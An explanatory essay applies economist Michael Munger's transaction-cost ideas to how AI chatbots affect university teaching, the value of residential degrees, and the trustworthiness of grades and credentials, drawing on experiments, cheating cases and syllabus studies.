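# Michael Munger on AI, Large Language Models and the Future of Higher Education

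## Munger's public record and the idea of transaction costs

Michael Munger is a political scientist and economist at Duke University in North Carolina. He studies institutions, from business firms to hereditary monarchies, and usually explains them by transaction costs, the time, effort and money it takes people to deal with one another. He has taught in universities since the 1980s, and as an economist he asks what they sell and why students pay so much for it. Those questions became more pressing in late 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model. A large language model is an AI system trained on text that can write, explain and answer questions in ordinary language. The linguist Baron (2023) reported in *Even kids are worried ChatGPT will make them lazy plagiarists* that teachers soon began to worry about how they would recognise work that a machine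 had written.

Munger's fullest discussion of universities dates from 2020, before large language models were widely used. He therefore mostly offers a way of thinking about AI, based on the idea of transaction costs, that other people can apply.

Munger earned a doctorate in economics at Washington University in St. Louis in 1984, worked at the Federal Trade Commission, and taught at Dartmouth, Texas and North Carolina before moving to Duke in 1997, according to the James G. Martin Center's author profile, *Michael Munger*. Since 2023 he has hosted a podcast, *The Answer Is Transaction Costs*, with short weekly episodes in summer and long monthly interviews during the academic year. He is also a frequent guest on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's interview programme. Duke University's *Michael C. Munger* page lists his first appearance in April 2006, on ticket scalping. His 51st, in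 March 2026, was about basketball tickets (EconTalk, 2026).

The podcast's name comes from Munger's dissertation defence. Munger tells the story in *Why Bosses Don't Wear Bunny Slippers*, an episode from August 2024. Douglass North, a committee member who later won a Nobel Prize for work on institutions, asked a question Munger could not answer, so Munger went to the board and wrote equations. After about two minutes North stopped him and said that the answer was transaction costs.

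### What a transaction cost is

Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on and completing an exchange, and making sure the other side delivers. They are added to the cost of producing what is exchanged. In *Polycentricity, Transaction Costs, and Sharing*, the slides for a talk to a walking and cycling summit, Munger (2018) shows their effect using a widget, the economist's stand-in for any good.

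Person A owns a widget and would sell it for anything above $1. Person B would pay anything below $5. A trade would make them $4 better off in total. But finding each other, settling terms and guarding against being cheated would cost them $7, so they don't trade and may never learn that they could have. An entrepreneur then writes software that cuts the $7 to $1. B pays $4, which is $1 less than the widget is worth to B, and A receives $2, which is $1 more than A's minimum. The entrepreneur keeps $1, and the last dollar covers the remaining transaction costs. A, B and the entrepreneur gain $3 in total, although no one has made a new widget.

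If *v* is the most the buyer would pay, *c* the least the seller would accept and *t* the transaction cost, a trade is worth making only when *v* − *c* > *t*. In the example, *v* − *c* stays at 4 while the software lowers *t* from 7 to 1.

Much of *t* never appears on a bill. Munger likes to ask students whether Starbucks has surge pricing, and on EconTalk he explained that he thinks it does, because a $7 latte at the end of a 20-minute queue costs $7 plus 20 minutes. The example also shows that the concept is blurry at its edges, since a buyer deciding whether to bother does not care which part of the burden is production and which is transaction. In a letters episode of *The Answer Is Transaction Costs*, Munger asked whether anyone can really separate the cost of a thing from the costs of buying or selling it. The distinction is still useful because a technology can lower one of these costs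 without changing the other.

### Coase and the size of the firm

Ronald Coase, a British economist and another Nobel laureate, used transaction costs to explain why firms exist if markets are so good at directing resources, a question that standard theory did not address. Inside a firm, prices direct very little. In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), Coase pointed out that a workman moves from one department to another because a superior orders him to, not because relative prices have changed. Munger makes the same point by observing that people come home and say the boss was in a bad mood, never that prices were.

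His podcast episode takes the puzzle to an extreme with a story about an invented boss. The boss hands some in-house services to an outside contractor, watches the share price rise 18% in six months, and wonders why the company has employees at all. So he fires everyone, signs contracts for design, parts, assembly and shipping, and stays at home. On the first morning he finds 1,239 emails and 485 missed calls. The parts supplier is running at least a week late, none of the other contractors can start without the parts, and within three days the boss is out of a job. Each contract had looked cheaper than an employee, but he had not counted the cost of making the contracts fit together in time, which he used to do by giving orders.

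Coase concluded that a firm takes on tasks until arranging one more inside costs as much as buying it outside. As a made-up example, suppose that buying any task from an outsider costs $10 in contracting and checking, on top of the work itself. Managing the first task in-house costs $2, the second $4, the third $6 and so on, because the manager has less attention to give each new task. The firm will keep five tasks inside, since the fifth costs $10 either way. If software cuts the cost of dealing with outsiders to $4, the firm will keep only two. Munger draws the same general conclusion, that firms are larger when transaction costs are higher.

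The effect of a new technology on the size of firms depends on how it changes the gap between the two costs. Software can shrink firms by making outsiders easier to hire or let them grow by making staff easier to supervise, and a single tool may do both. A university is a firm in Coase's sense, since it employs lecturers, examiners and advisers whom students could in principle hire one at a time. One would have to know which of the two costs AI lowers more before concluding that it will break up universities.

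Technology can also cut one transaction cost while raising another. Munger reads out a case from the economist Richard Langlois about wheat in the American Midwest. Before the railway, farmers sold wheat by the sack. Buyers knew which farmer each sack came from, so they could judge the grain by the farmer's reputation, but handling was expensive, and the burlap bags alone cost two to four cents apiece. Railways and mechanical grain elevators made it cheap to ship wheat in bulk, but they mixed the grain of many farmers together, so buyers could no longer rely on a farmer's reputation. The Chicago exchange instead had to create standard grades, persuade farmers and buyers to accept them, and pay inspectors. In the terms of Langlois's paper, a large one-time cost of setting standards replaced many small costs on every sack.

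The case fits the current problem with student essays rather well, because easily generated machine-written text also makes it hard to know whose work one is reading. This is an application of Munger's example, which was about wheat.

### Triangulation, transfer and trust

Coase explained why transaction costs matter, and Munger is interested in what happens when somebody finds a way to sell reductions in them. That is the theme of *Tomorrow 3.0* (Munger, 2018), a short book from Cambridge University Press on companies such as Uber and Airbnb. In a passage quoted on the website Econlib, he describes transaction costs as "the sum of what I will call triangulation, transfer, and trust".

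In slides from the same year, Munger defines the three terms. Triangulation is information about who and where the other party is, and agreement on terms, including the price. Transfer is a way to move the payment and the good immediately and as invisibly as possible. Trust is a way of "outsourcing assurance" that the other side is honest and will perform the contract, so two strangers need not know anything about each other's character if a third party will vouch for both. The boundaries between the three are loose, and Munger has at times counted haggling over the price as part of transfer.

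In the title of the book's fourth chapter, Munger says that Uber sells all three. Suppose a woman needs to cross town, and a man two streets away has a car and a free half-hour. She does not know he exists, and if he pulled up and offered her a lift, she would be sensible to refuse.

A rider opens the app, which reads her phone's location and matches her with a driver. This lowers the cost of finding each other, the first half of triangulation. The app then shows a fare she can accept or decline, which makes the second half, agreeing on terms, easier because nobody bargains at the kerb. After the driver takes her across town, the app handles transfer by charging her card and crediting his account, so they need no cash and neither sees the other's bank details.

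The passenger and the driver had reason to trust each other before she got in. The company knows who he is, shows her his name, number plate and rating, and records the route. He knows that she has a working payment card and a rating of her own to protect. If something goes wrong, each has somewhere to complain.

A taxi company could have sold her the same ride by hiring a driver and giving him a company car. Munger contrasts an entrepreneur who produces the service with one who writes software that helps A find B. The taxi company is a firm in Coase's sense, which exists because transaction costs are too high for strangers to deal directly. The software lowers those costs enough to remove part of the reason for the firm.

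In Munger's account, more things also count as excess capacity as transaction costs fall. Suits in a wardrobe are just in storage until someone can easily rent them out. But a power drill, though idle nearly all its life, may still be too cheap to be worth sharing, according to the slides.

The app does not drive the car, whereas a language model that explains a theorem to a student supplies the service itself. In Munger's terms, that lowers the cost of production. Whether the model also helps the student find the right course (triangulation) or gives an employer grounds to rely on what the student has learned (trust) are separate questions, and it could do one without the other. Munger has not applied his scheme to AI in this way, but it is useful here because it separates the claim that teaching has become cheap from the claim that the university has become unnecessary.

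### What Munger has said since ChatGPT

Munger has no known prepared argument about AI and universities from 2023 or later. The closest are two passing remarks, one on college applications and one on a chatbot's answer, and neither covers AI's effects on teaching or degrees.

The first came in August 2024. A listener had written to ask why selective schools and colleges interview so many applicants they will reject. Munger guessed that people can misrepresent their quality in a written application and that an interview may reveal more, then said twice that he did not know. He did not mention AI.

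The second came on the EconTalk episode recorded on 4 January 2026 and aired on 16 March. Munger had asked an AI system which college basketball team has the biggest home-court advantage, and it immediately answered Duke. He asked for the evidence, and Duke was not in the top ten on either home-versus-away betting lines or score differences. When pressed for its basis, the system replied that everyone says so. The story is a good example of a confident answer based only on reputation, and it took a questioner who knew which figures to ask for. But Munger told it to make a point about basketball, and he drew no lesson for students or teachers.

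In the same conversation, Munger explains why Duke gives free tickets to students who camp in tents for weeks, when it could sell those tickets for a lot of money. He had already written an essay on this for the American Institute for Economic Research. The argument is about belonging on a campus, which bears on the value of a residential degree, but it doesn't involve AI.

Munger's other EconTalk appearances had other announced subjects. *Michael Munger on Obedience to the Unenforceable* (19 June 2023) is about the unwritten rules that lie between law and free choice. He returned in September 2024 to discuss the legal theorist Bruno Leoni, and in January 2025 to discuss Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. *What Is Capitalism?* followed in July 2025, and his 52nd appearance, on public choice (the economic analysis of politics), came later in 2026. Roberts's guest for a 2026 EconTalk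 episode on AI, education and work was the economist Tyler Cowen.

Munger's written record looks similar. The essays listed on Civitas Institute's *Michael Munger* page from October 2025 to February 2026 have titles about bailouts, efficiency, welfare fraud, Franklin Roosevelt and economic regulation. Econlib's *Michael Munger* page has two posts from October 2019 on students who sell their lecture notes, but his two posts there since ChatGPT's release, both from February 2024, have titles about food. Episode summaries for *The Answer Is Transaction Costs* up to mid-2026 cover topics from Adam Smith to ransomware and Chilean building permits, and no episode is described as being about AI and universities. Titles and summaries are weak evidence of what was said in an hour-long episode, and he could easily have mentioned chatbots in one of them. He may also have given a fuller view in his essays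 for the American Institute for Economic Research or the Martin Center, which specialises in higher education.

A search for "Munger" on this topic will soon turn up Kevin Munger, Michael Munger's son, whose views are not necessarily his father's. In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, Kevin argues that the university will survive AI but that people may not like what it becomes. The notes to *Permissionless Innovation*, an episode of The Answer Is Transaction Costs about whether inventors should need approval in advance, jokingly cast Kevin as the voice saying "Not so fast".

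The 2020 interview, EconTalk's 750th episode, was prompted by the pandemic and discussed the future of higher education. It predates ChatGPT by about two years, so Munger was judging the university's prospects before most students had used a machine that could teach them or write for them.

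## Cheaper teaching and the value of the residential degree

In EconTalk's *Michael Munger on the Future of Higher Education* (17 August 2020), Munger and Roberts discussed whether the pandemic might give colleges a chance to experiment. Munger believed that the "top" schools could survive the uncertainty and thrive in the long run, but that "second-tier" institutions could have a harder time. Online courses were competing with them even before the pandemic, fewer and fewer new students were willing to pay high fees, and neither problem would go away.

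The forecast makes sense if students at top private universities are paying largely for things that an online class does not include. Otherwise, a cheap online class might be expected to hurt these universities most, since they charge some of the highest prices. Munger's general ideas suggest what else their students are paying for. The argument below is a reconstruction from those ideas, with AI added, and not a record of what he told Roberts.

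### What tuition buys

A university sells a bundle of services at one price. Students get instruction, the company of other students, timetables and deadlines that make them work, and a certificate that employers recognise. Online classes and language models compete mainly with the instruction.

Some made-up numbers show why this could hurt one university and spare another. Suppose a year's instruction is worth $20,000 to a student wherever she gets it. At a famous university, the rest of the bundle is worth another $80,000 to her and the price is $70,000, so enrolling leaves her $30,000 better off. At a lesser-known college, the rest is worth $15,000 and the price is $30,000, so she gains $5,000. Private tutors would charge $18,000 for the same instruction, so she would gain only $2,000 by hiring them, less than she would by enrolling at either university.

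Now suppose AI can provide that instruction for $2,000. Studying alone would leave her $18,000 better off. She would still choose the famous university, but the lesser-known college would have to cut its price from $30,000 to below $17,000 to keep her.

The result depends heavily on the $15,000. If employers insist on a degree, the rest of the college's bundle might be worth more than $28,000 to her, and she would enrol at the full price no matter how well the AI taught. A college with low fees might be safe too. The college in the example is in trouble because it charges a lot for instruction and offers little else, which is a narrower category than "second-tier".

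### Whether AI teaches well

The example also assumes that AI teaches as well as a college does. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested a similar assumption with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective residential college in Vermont.

In spring 2025 each student spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and writing an essay on it. The study randomly assigned students to a room that allowed AI or one that banned it. Where AI was allowed, each computer had a ChatGPT account open, running GPT-4o. Everyone had a short introductory reading and could search the web. All the students then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, 204 of them came back for a ten-question test and a second essay, again without AI.

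Students without AI got 56.3% of the first test right, and students with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher, or about a third of a question. A week later, students without AI got 49.5% right, and the gap was 5.1 points. Each gap is 0.27 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary, which is close to the 0.29 that Contractor and Reyes cite for structured tutoring by people. Both gaps are statistically significant at the 5% level. Only about two-thirds of the students with access used it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. But students with access also broke the test rules more often, which could account for up to about a third of the gain on the first test.

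The results for essays were different. Students using AI wrote only slightly better essays on average, and the difference could have been due to chance. A week later, writing without AI, the same students scored higher than the others on clarity and relevance to the question, though the gain in overall quality was still uncertain.

This is fairly good evidence that a chatbot can help a student learn, but weaker evidence that it can replace a course. The students without AI had a reading, Google and Wikipedia but no lecturer, so the experiment compared private study with AI to private study without it. It also covered half an hour's work, while a degree takes years. Students in 2026 have much stronger models than GPT-4o. These newer models should explain things better, but they can also do more of the students' work for them.

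Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to class 49% of the AI users as working with the AI, for example by asking it to explain a concept, and 32% as having it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote essays that were 0.54 standard deviations better while they had access, but a week later the advantage was 0.02. Students who worked with the AI kept more of their gain on the knowledge test, although the estimates for these smaller groups are imprecise. Students also chose how to use the AI, so the more conscientious ones may have asked for explanations more often.

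Other experiments had similar results. Contractor and Reyes collected 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments, excluding their own, and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, though the estimates varied widely. In one experiment, high-school students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam taken without it. In another, an AI tutor based on the course text raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations. How much students learn from AI seems to depend on whether they still have to do the work themselves.

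### Structure and deadlines

Staff in the Middlebury laboratory did some of this. They asked students to put their phones away, had proctors watch the room, and gave a cash lottery ticket for each correct answer. Students with and without AI spent almost the same time on the task, about 33 minutes, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching.

Few students work under those conditions in their own rooms. Contractor and Reyes note that the laboratory offered little else to do, whereas in ordinary coursework many students use AI to finish sooner. They therefore do not conclude that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

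A residential college does over several years roughly what the laboratory did for an hour. It sets hours and deadlines, and puts students among other people who are working to them. A language model can draw up a study plan and send reminders, but a student who is tired of it can close the window. If AI makes explanations nearly free, the will to sit down and use them becomes scarcer than the explanations, and a college that supplies it may be worth more than before. This argument applies Munger's way of thinking, and it does not obviously favour the top schools, since deadlines also work at colleges without prestige.

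### The company of other students

Speaking about basketball on EconTalk in 2026, Munger said elite universities try to raise revenue in almost every way they can, from food and housing to tuition, which he put at $75,000 a year before discounts. Citing the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen, he said that being a nonprofit doesn't change this. A nonprofit has no owner who can keep the surplus, so people are more willing to donate to it.

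Duke's free basketball tickets are the exception. They cover about 1,200 places at the home game against the University of North Carolina, where even poor seats were reselling for $1,100 each when Munger checked. Students camp for about six weeks to get the best of these places. Up to 12 share a tent, and the tent loses its place in line if fewer than a third of them are there when student monitors sound an air horn, sometimes in the middle of the night.

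Munger's explanation is that a severe initiation creates solidarity, as it does among fighter pilots. His younger son camped in 2011, had a horrible time and still keeps in touch with his tentmates. Munger said, without giving figures, that students who camp are far more likely to give money to Duke and to keep giving for a very long time. He accepted that some of this is selection, since a student willing to sleep in the cold for Duke might well have donated anyway, but he thought the camping was partly the cause. Roberts wondered whether anyone had studied how camping affected graduates' starting salaries, given the classes they might miss, and Munger cited no such study.

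The evidence is thin, but it does explain how a university can profit from something it gives away. Students come partly for the company, and some pay for it decades later as donors. Cheaper instruction doesn't change this part of the bundle, because a chatbot may be pleasant to study with but can't provide the company of eleven people who spent February in the same tent.

Campus friendships may not protect the top schools in particular, because students can make close friends at any college. Munger did not go as far as recommending Duke's tents to other universities. Duke students wrote the rules, and the tradition grew out of an existing culture. The top schools have a clearer advantage in money, since a university with rich and loyal graduates can survive a bad decade that would close a college that depends on tuition.

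### Which tasks belong inside

Under Coase's test, a firm should do a task itself only if that costs less than buying it from outsiders. Explaining a theorem to a student at two in the morning now fails this test, because a chatbot costs less than having a lecturer available at that hour. A large lecture in which nobody asks questions is also hard to defend on cost.

But a university could buy the same chatbot, use it for routine explanation, and put its staff's time into seminars and supervised work. AI then lowers the cost of instruction inside the university as well as outside, and the university's advantage, if it has one, comes from combining AI with things that are hard to buy separately.

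Structure is difficult to buy separately, because a student who hired someone to set deadlines could fire that person the first time a deadline was inconvenient. A student who enrols accepts a timetable much as Coase's workman accepts orders, and part of the timetable's value is that she can't renegotiate it every week. The company of other students is also difficult to buy separately, since each student comes because the others will be there. Certification is a harder case, because it depends on knowing whose work the university is marking.

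The remaining tasks may not need a university in its present form. An entrepreneur could rent a building, admit ambitious 18-year-olds, set a timetable and let AI do the teaching. This would give students structure and company without the expense of a faculty. But the entrepreneur would have to persuade good students to enroll before others had, and employers to take the certificate seriously. Old universities overcame most of these transaction costs long ago.

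### Whether weaker institutions suffer first

Munger's forecast for second-tier colleges is hard to apply to AI because both of the pressures he named are older than ChatGPT. If a small college closes in 2026 because too few applicants can pay, that fits what he said in 2020 but isn't evidence for an effect of AI. Such evidence would have to show students turning down colleges they could afford and learning with AI instead, and turning down weaker colleges more often than stronger ones of similar price.

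One result from Middlebury even suggests the opposite. Access to AI raised first-test scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations among students in the bottom quarter by grades or admissions-test scores, compared with 0.40 in the third quarter by admissions-test scores. If that holds generally, students at top universities could most easily do without a teacher, and students at weaker colleges need their teachers more. But each quarter contained only about 50 students, and even Middlebury's bottom quarter is strong by national standards, so this is weak evidence at best.

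Applicants may also overestimate what AI can do for them when they choose. Students in the room without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25 points, about five times the effect Contractor and Reyes measured a week later. Students who had just had access to it guessed about 4 points. A college could therefore lose applicants well before AI could replace its courses.

### Kevin Munger's case for survival

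Munger's son Kevin, a political scientist who studies emerging technologies, makes a more general argument in the magazine Asterisk. He expects universities to survive AI by changing, as they have before. He relies partly on a working paper by the economists David Cutler and Edward Glaeser, who argue that universities have lasted nearly a millennium by reinventing themselves. Oxford, for example, has been teaching since the 11th century but now has very little in common with what it was then.

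He also points to massive open online courses (MOOCs), which put university lectures online for anyone to watch. He argues that MOOCs would have replaced universities if universities were only about information. Students kept enrolling after good lectures became very cheap, which supports the idea of the bundle. The example is less convincing as a guide to AI, because a recorded lecture cannot answer a question, and explaining concepts was the Middlebury students' most common use of ChatGPT.

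Kevin Munger uses the same history against Tyler Cowen, who he says was as enthusiastic about MOOCs a decade earlier as he is about AI. On EconTalk in February 2026, Cowen argued that college classes should spend significant time on learning to use AI. He and Roberts also discussed whether college is valuable for helping students become the people they want to be, apart from mastering a subject. Cowen was too hopeful about MOOCs, but he could still be right about AI, and teaching students to use it is a proposal for changing the university from within.

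Most of the essay is about research. Kevin Munger thinks universities are valuable because they are slow. Academics have kept some surveys and economic datasets going for decades, which almost no company has a reason to do, and he expects such work to matter more as AI speeds up everything else. He says little about teaching, except that academics talk for a living and that AI is still much worse at talking than at writing. He presents this as only a short-term advantage.

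Munger adds the condition that professors adopt AI on their own terms, use the time it saves to read and to check other people's work, and offer services that the public values. Otherwise, he fears, they will try to ban it and, like a dockworkers' union, hold back better technology to protect their way of life.

Michael Munger and his son Kevin could both be right, because a university system can last a thousand years while many of the colleges in it fail. Kevin's examples are Oxford and Harvard, and he notes that universities have graduates in powerful positions almost everywhere. In 2020 his father was worried about the colleges with fewer such graduates.

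## Student writing, assessment and the trustworthiness of a degree

Munger's fullest known comments on student work are in two Econlib posts from October 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The posts are about a student who tried to sell exam notes. He has no known comments on AI-written essays.

The student had advertised notes for the final exam in Munger's introductory political economy course, asking $20 to $50 and guaranteeing an A. In the first post, on 10 October, Munger was delighted but a little mystified, since he gives out the exam questions himself. Students get twelve questions just after Halloween and may form groups to divide the work. A dice roll then determines which three the class must answer. Three essays are a fair test of all twelve because, if three different questions are chosen at random, a student who has prepared only six has a 9% chance of having prepared all three.

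Four days later Munger considered an objection from other professors that buying notes cheats students out of learning to put the material together. He replied that students probably can't memorise essays of 500 words or more, so those who can write good answers to all twelve questions must have learned the material. "I don't care much how they came by this knowledge," he wrote, though he ended by asking readers whether he was right. He also observed that the notes would help a student most if nobody else bought them. If the whole class bought them, the average would rise and, with grading on a curve, perhaps nobody would gain.

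A chatbot can now write such notes for every student at almost no cost. By Munger's reasoning, this should matter little in his course, because students still have to write the essays in the exam. A professor who assigns a take-home essay has to care more about where the answer came from.

Duke gives all its undergraduates ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, according to Duke Today (2026). In the Duke Chronicle's *My losing battle against AI cheating* (2025), another Duke professor, whose courses rely heavily on papers, reported finding eight AI-written assignments in two classes that semester and having "doubtless missed others".

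### What an A tells an employer

Employers can't directly see how capable a graduate is, so they look at grades. A grade is a signal, an observable sign of a hidden quality, and it is informative only if capable students earn it more often than less capable students.

In a hypothetical group of 200 students, half are capable. Before AI, 90% of the capable students and 20% of the others earn an A on a take-home essay. Of the 110 students with an A, 90 are capable, so a student with an A has an 82% chance of being capable. With AI, the rates rise to 95% and 80%. Now 95 of the 175 students with an A are capable, and the chance falls to 54%.

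An employer who had seen no grades would have guessed 50%, so an A now provides almost no information. The capable students lose the most, because an employer can no longer tell them from the 80 others with the same grade. Not getting an A is still informative, since only 5 of the 25 students without one are capable, but few employers need help avoiding the bottom eighth of a class.

*Brown Professor Suspects Most of His Class Used AI to Cheat* (Whitford, 2026) describes the case of Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University. He set his first take-home midterm in spring 2026, after a mass shooting on campus had made some students anxious about sitting in a classroom. His course usually attracted up to 30 students, but this time it had 86, which he attributed to the promise of take-home exams. The exam was harder than usual, yet the average score was 96%, compared with earlier averages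 of 65% to 80%. When Serrano and his graders gave the exam to ChatGPT, it produced the same contrived proof by contradiction that many students had handed in, although a direct proof was the obvious choice.

Serrano then moved the final exam into a classroom. Eighteen students dropped the course, and nine more stayed enrolled but didn't take the exam. The average was 48.6%, and it had never before been below 65%.

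The gap between the two averages isn't an exact measure of cheating, because students who expected to take the final at home may have studied less, and the take-home format may have attracted weaker students. If it did attract weaker students, an A is less reliable evidence of ability both because of AI and because fewer of the students are capable. In the illustration, if only 30% of the class are capable and the rates with AI stay the same, a student with an A has only a 34% chance of being capable.

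### The price of checking

A professor can find out whether students understand their own essays by questioning them about the essays. Fifteen-minute oral exams for 120 students take 30 hours. If an examiner is paid $60 an hour (a made-up figure), the exams cost $1,800, or $15 a student. For a student who took 32 such courses over a degree, the university would spend $480 on oral exams, which is very little next to the tuition at an expensive university. Finding the time is harder, because examiners have to know the course, and the people who know it are already teaching it.

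Fifteen minutes is also optimistic. In *Fun, Not Fear*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) recommends half-hour blocks, including ten minutes to reread the student's work and five to write notes afterwards. That would take 60 hours for 120 students. DeLong estimates the extra work at about thirty hours and thinks it is worthwhile, partly because defending an essay aloud is good teaching and replaces some other grading. But he accepts that underpaid lecturers would suffer, and says universities that want the work done should budget for it.

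A written exam in a hall takes much less staff time to supervise. Three people watching 120 students for two hours use six hours of labour, plus marking. Suppose the exam separates students as well as the essay did before AI, with 90% of the capable and 20% of the others passing. If luck on the essay is unrelated to luck on the exam, a student who gets an A on the AI-era essay and passes the exam has an 84% chance of being capable, compared with 82% based on the exam alone. A university could therefore keep the essay for teaching and lose almost nothing by leaving it out of the grade.

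### How far instructors have changed their courses

In *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, measured how much of this has happened. He collected about 1.1 million syllabi from some 25 American colleges and universities, most of them in Texas, where the law requires universities to post syllabi. He followed the same courses over time and used a language model to extract their AI policies and the weight each course gave to essays, exams and other work.

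Instructors noticed AI quickly. Before ChatGPT's release, fewer than 1% of syllabi mentioned AI tools, and by autumn 2025 more than half had a policy, usually a restrictive one. But the restrictions may be softening. In a separate study of 31,692 syllabi from one large Texas university, Igor Chirikov found that strict rules had eased in every discipline except the arts and humanities, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds*.

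The grading itself changed much less. By autumn 2025 the weight on essays was 11% lower than in autumn 2022, so an essay worth 20% of the grade would now be worth about 18%. The weight on participation and presentations rose slightly. During the pandemic, by contrast, courses moved about 2 percentage points of the grade away from exams in a single semester, mostly to homework. Light points out that this shift lasted for years after classrooms reopened. So when ChatGPT was released, many courses based more of the grade on unsupervised work than they had before the pandemic.

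This is hard to reconcile with news reports. Gecker (2025) reported in *ChatGPT bans evolve into 'AI literacy'* that take-home tests and essays were becoming obsolete. Fortune (2025) reported that David Joyner of Georgia Tech had heard that sales of blue books, the booklets for handwritten exams, were up by about 50% nationwide, and that Berkeley's bookstore had seen an 80% rise over two years. But Light told Pendergrass in *AI and the Future of College with Jacob Light* that he doesn't see the return of the blue book in his data.

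Both could be right, because an exam that moves from home to a classroom can keep the same share of the grade. Light found a modest fall in the proportion of courses with unsupervised exams, which was between 5% and 15% in 2022–23, though some of that fall may reflect the end of pandemic habits. Syllabi also might not show that an instructor who still assigns an essay for 20% of the grade now has students write it in class.

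Light's main explanation for the slow response is that COVID made in-person exams impossible, whereas AI has made homework less informative but instructors can still assign it. Instructors are also unsure what role AI will play, and redesigning a course takes time. Munger's way of thinking suggests a further reason. A professor who holds oral exams spends hours on them, while the benefit, an employer's greater trust in the degree, goes to every graduate of the university. One professor can do little for the degree's reputation, so it makes sense to wait for a central rule.

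Some universities may be starting to change how they test students. In Education Next's *Higher Ed Has Withstood Past Innovative Shocks*, the Harvard political scientist Paul Peterson told Light that Harvard used to make take-home finals easy and in-class ones difficult, but had begun to do the reverse in the previous six months. Light replied that such changes may come with a lag. He said that, meanwhile, one cohort has gone through college without good measures of whether its degrees represent the same skills as degrees did four or five years ago.

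### Whether AI makes credentials cheaper

A credential costs money to produce because somebody has to write and mark a test. People also have to believe the credential, and establishing that trust is part of the transaction cost. AI lowers the cost of producing a credential but raises the cost of establishing trust in it.

The case for cheaper credentials starts with marking. Language models can read student work and suggest grades and comments, though few faculty members used them for this in the period covered by The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation*. On EconTalk, Tyler Cowen went much further and said that AI could easily outcompete universities in certification. An AI would spend a day testing a person across many areas, then report on their strengths, weaknesses and even temperament, which is far more than a list of As and Bs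 covers. Cowen thinks universities hold back because they don't want to sell their services separately. If he is right, a testing company could sell such reports to anyone, including people who had taught themselves.

But the company would have to know who was taking the test. A candidate at home could use a second AI to answer the first, or have a cleverer friend sit the test. To prevent this, the company would need identity checks and a supervised room, which cost more as cheating gets easier. Suppose that writing and marking a test used to cost $40 a candidate and supervision $10. If AI cuts the first cost to $2 while supervision rises to $30, the total falls from $50 to $32. If supervision rises above $48, the credential costs more than before.

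Another problem with an unknown certificate is that employers have never seen how its holders perform. Georgia Tech's online master's in computer science, which costs about $7,000, avoids this problem because it carries the name of an established university. The program is therefore good evidence that a credential can be cheap without a campus, but weaker evidence that it doesn't need a university behind it.

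### Cowen's locked room

Cowen calls the cheating problem "much overrated", because he thinks universities could deal with it if they were willing to. He would have students do 2% or 3% of their college work in a locked room without AI. The university would compare this work with the rest and, if the two differed dramatically, call the student in for a chat and perhaps require more supervised essays. He wouldn't expel anyone on this evidence, since some people write badly when they are nervous.

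The plan is attractive because it would take little staff time. A student who writes 100 papers would write two or three of them under supervision, and nobody would need to hold an oral exam in every course. With so small a sample, the method would catch only large gaps between supervised and unsupervised work. Serrano's final was in effect this test applied to a whole class, and the gap was 47 points. Even then, Serrano told Whitford, the response from Brown's administrators was "meek", which supports Cowen's view that the obstacle is a lack of will. The plan also does little for employers unless transcripts show the supervised results, because a student with a suspicious gap would otherwise graduate with the same As.

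Cowen also wants students to spend about a third of course time learning to use AI. He doesn't think this would crowd out much else, since students can learn to question an AI about Homer's *Odyssey* while they study the poem. He says the main difficulty is that faculty don't know how to teach students to use AI. In his own course on the history of economic thought, he requires students to write their papers with AI, grades the joint product and holds it to a higher standard. He would still teach students to write without AI, mostly because writing is a way of learning to think.

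Grading what a student and an AI produce together means that using AI is no longer cheating, and it suits employers whose staff will use AI anyway. But employers can use the grade to judge students only if better students get better work out of the AI. The grade would be uninformative if one prompt earned everyone an A.

Roberts asked how a college built on AI tutoring could certify mastery, and offered the example of the late economist Walter Williams, who gave graduate students about a hundred hard questions on the first day and took the final exam from them. Munger's twelve questions and dice work the same way. Cowen answered that the college could simply test people and grade their papers.

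### Credentials from individual professors

Hollis Robbins, an English professor at the University of Utah and a former dean, described a more radical idea to Jay Caspian Kang of The New Yorker in May 2026. She said she had met young billionaires in Austin who were asking why a credential should come from an institution when it could come from a professor. One of them called the idea "OnlyProfessors", after the subscription site OnlyFans. This was dinner conversation, and Robbins didn't describe anyone issuing such credentials.

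The idea fits her complaint that colleges have made their courses interchangeable because almost 40% of students transfer at least once, so it no longer matters much who teaches them. She thinks students will instead pay to work with specialists who have knowledge that AI lacks. In terms of Munger's wheat example, the colleges have mixed the harvest of many farms, and Robbins's billionaires want to go back to sacks with the farmer's name on them.

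But buyers of sacks had to know the farmers. A professor in a small field can already vouch for a student to a dozen colleagues who know the professor's standards, roughly as a letter of recommendation does. A bank hiring 500 graduates would have to learn the standards of hundreds of professors, who would all be taking fees from the students they certified. Robbins herself calls the model an alternative, and worries about where "the great middle of America" would go.
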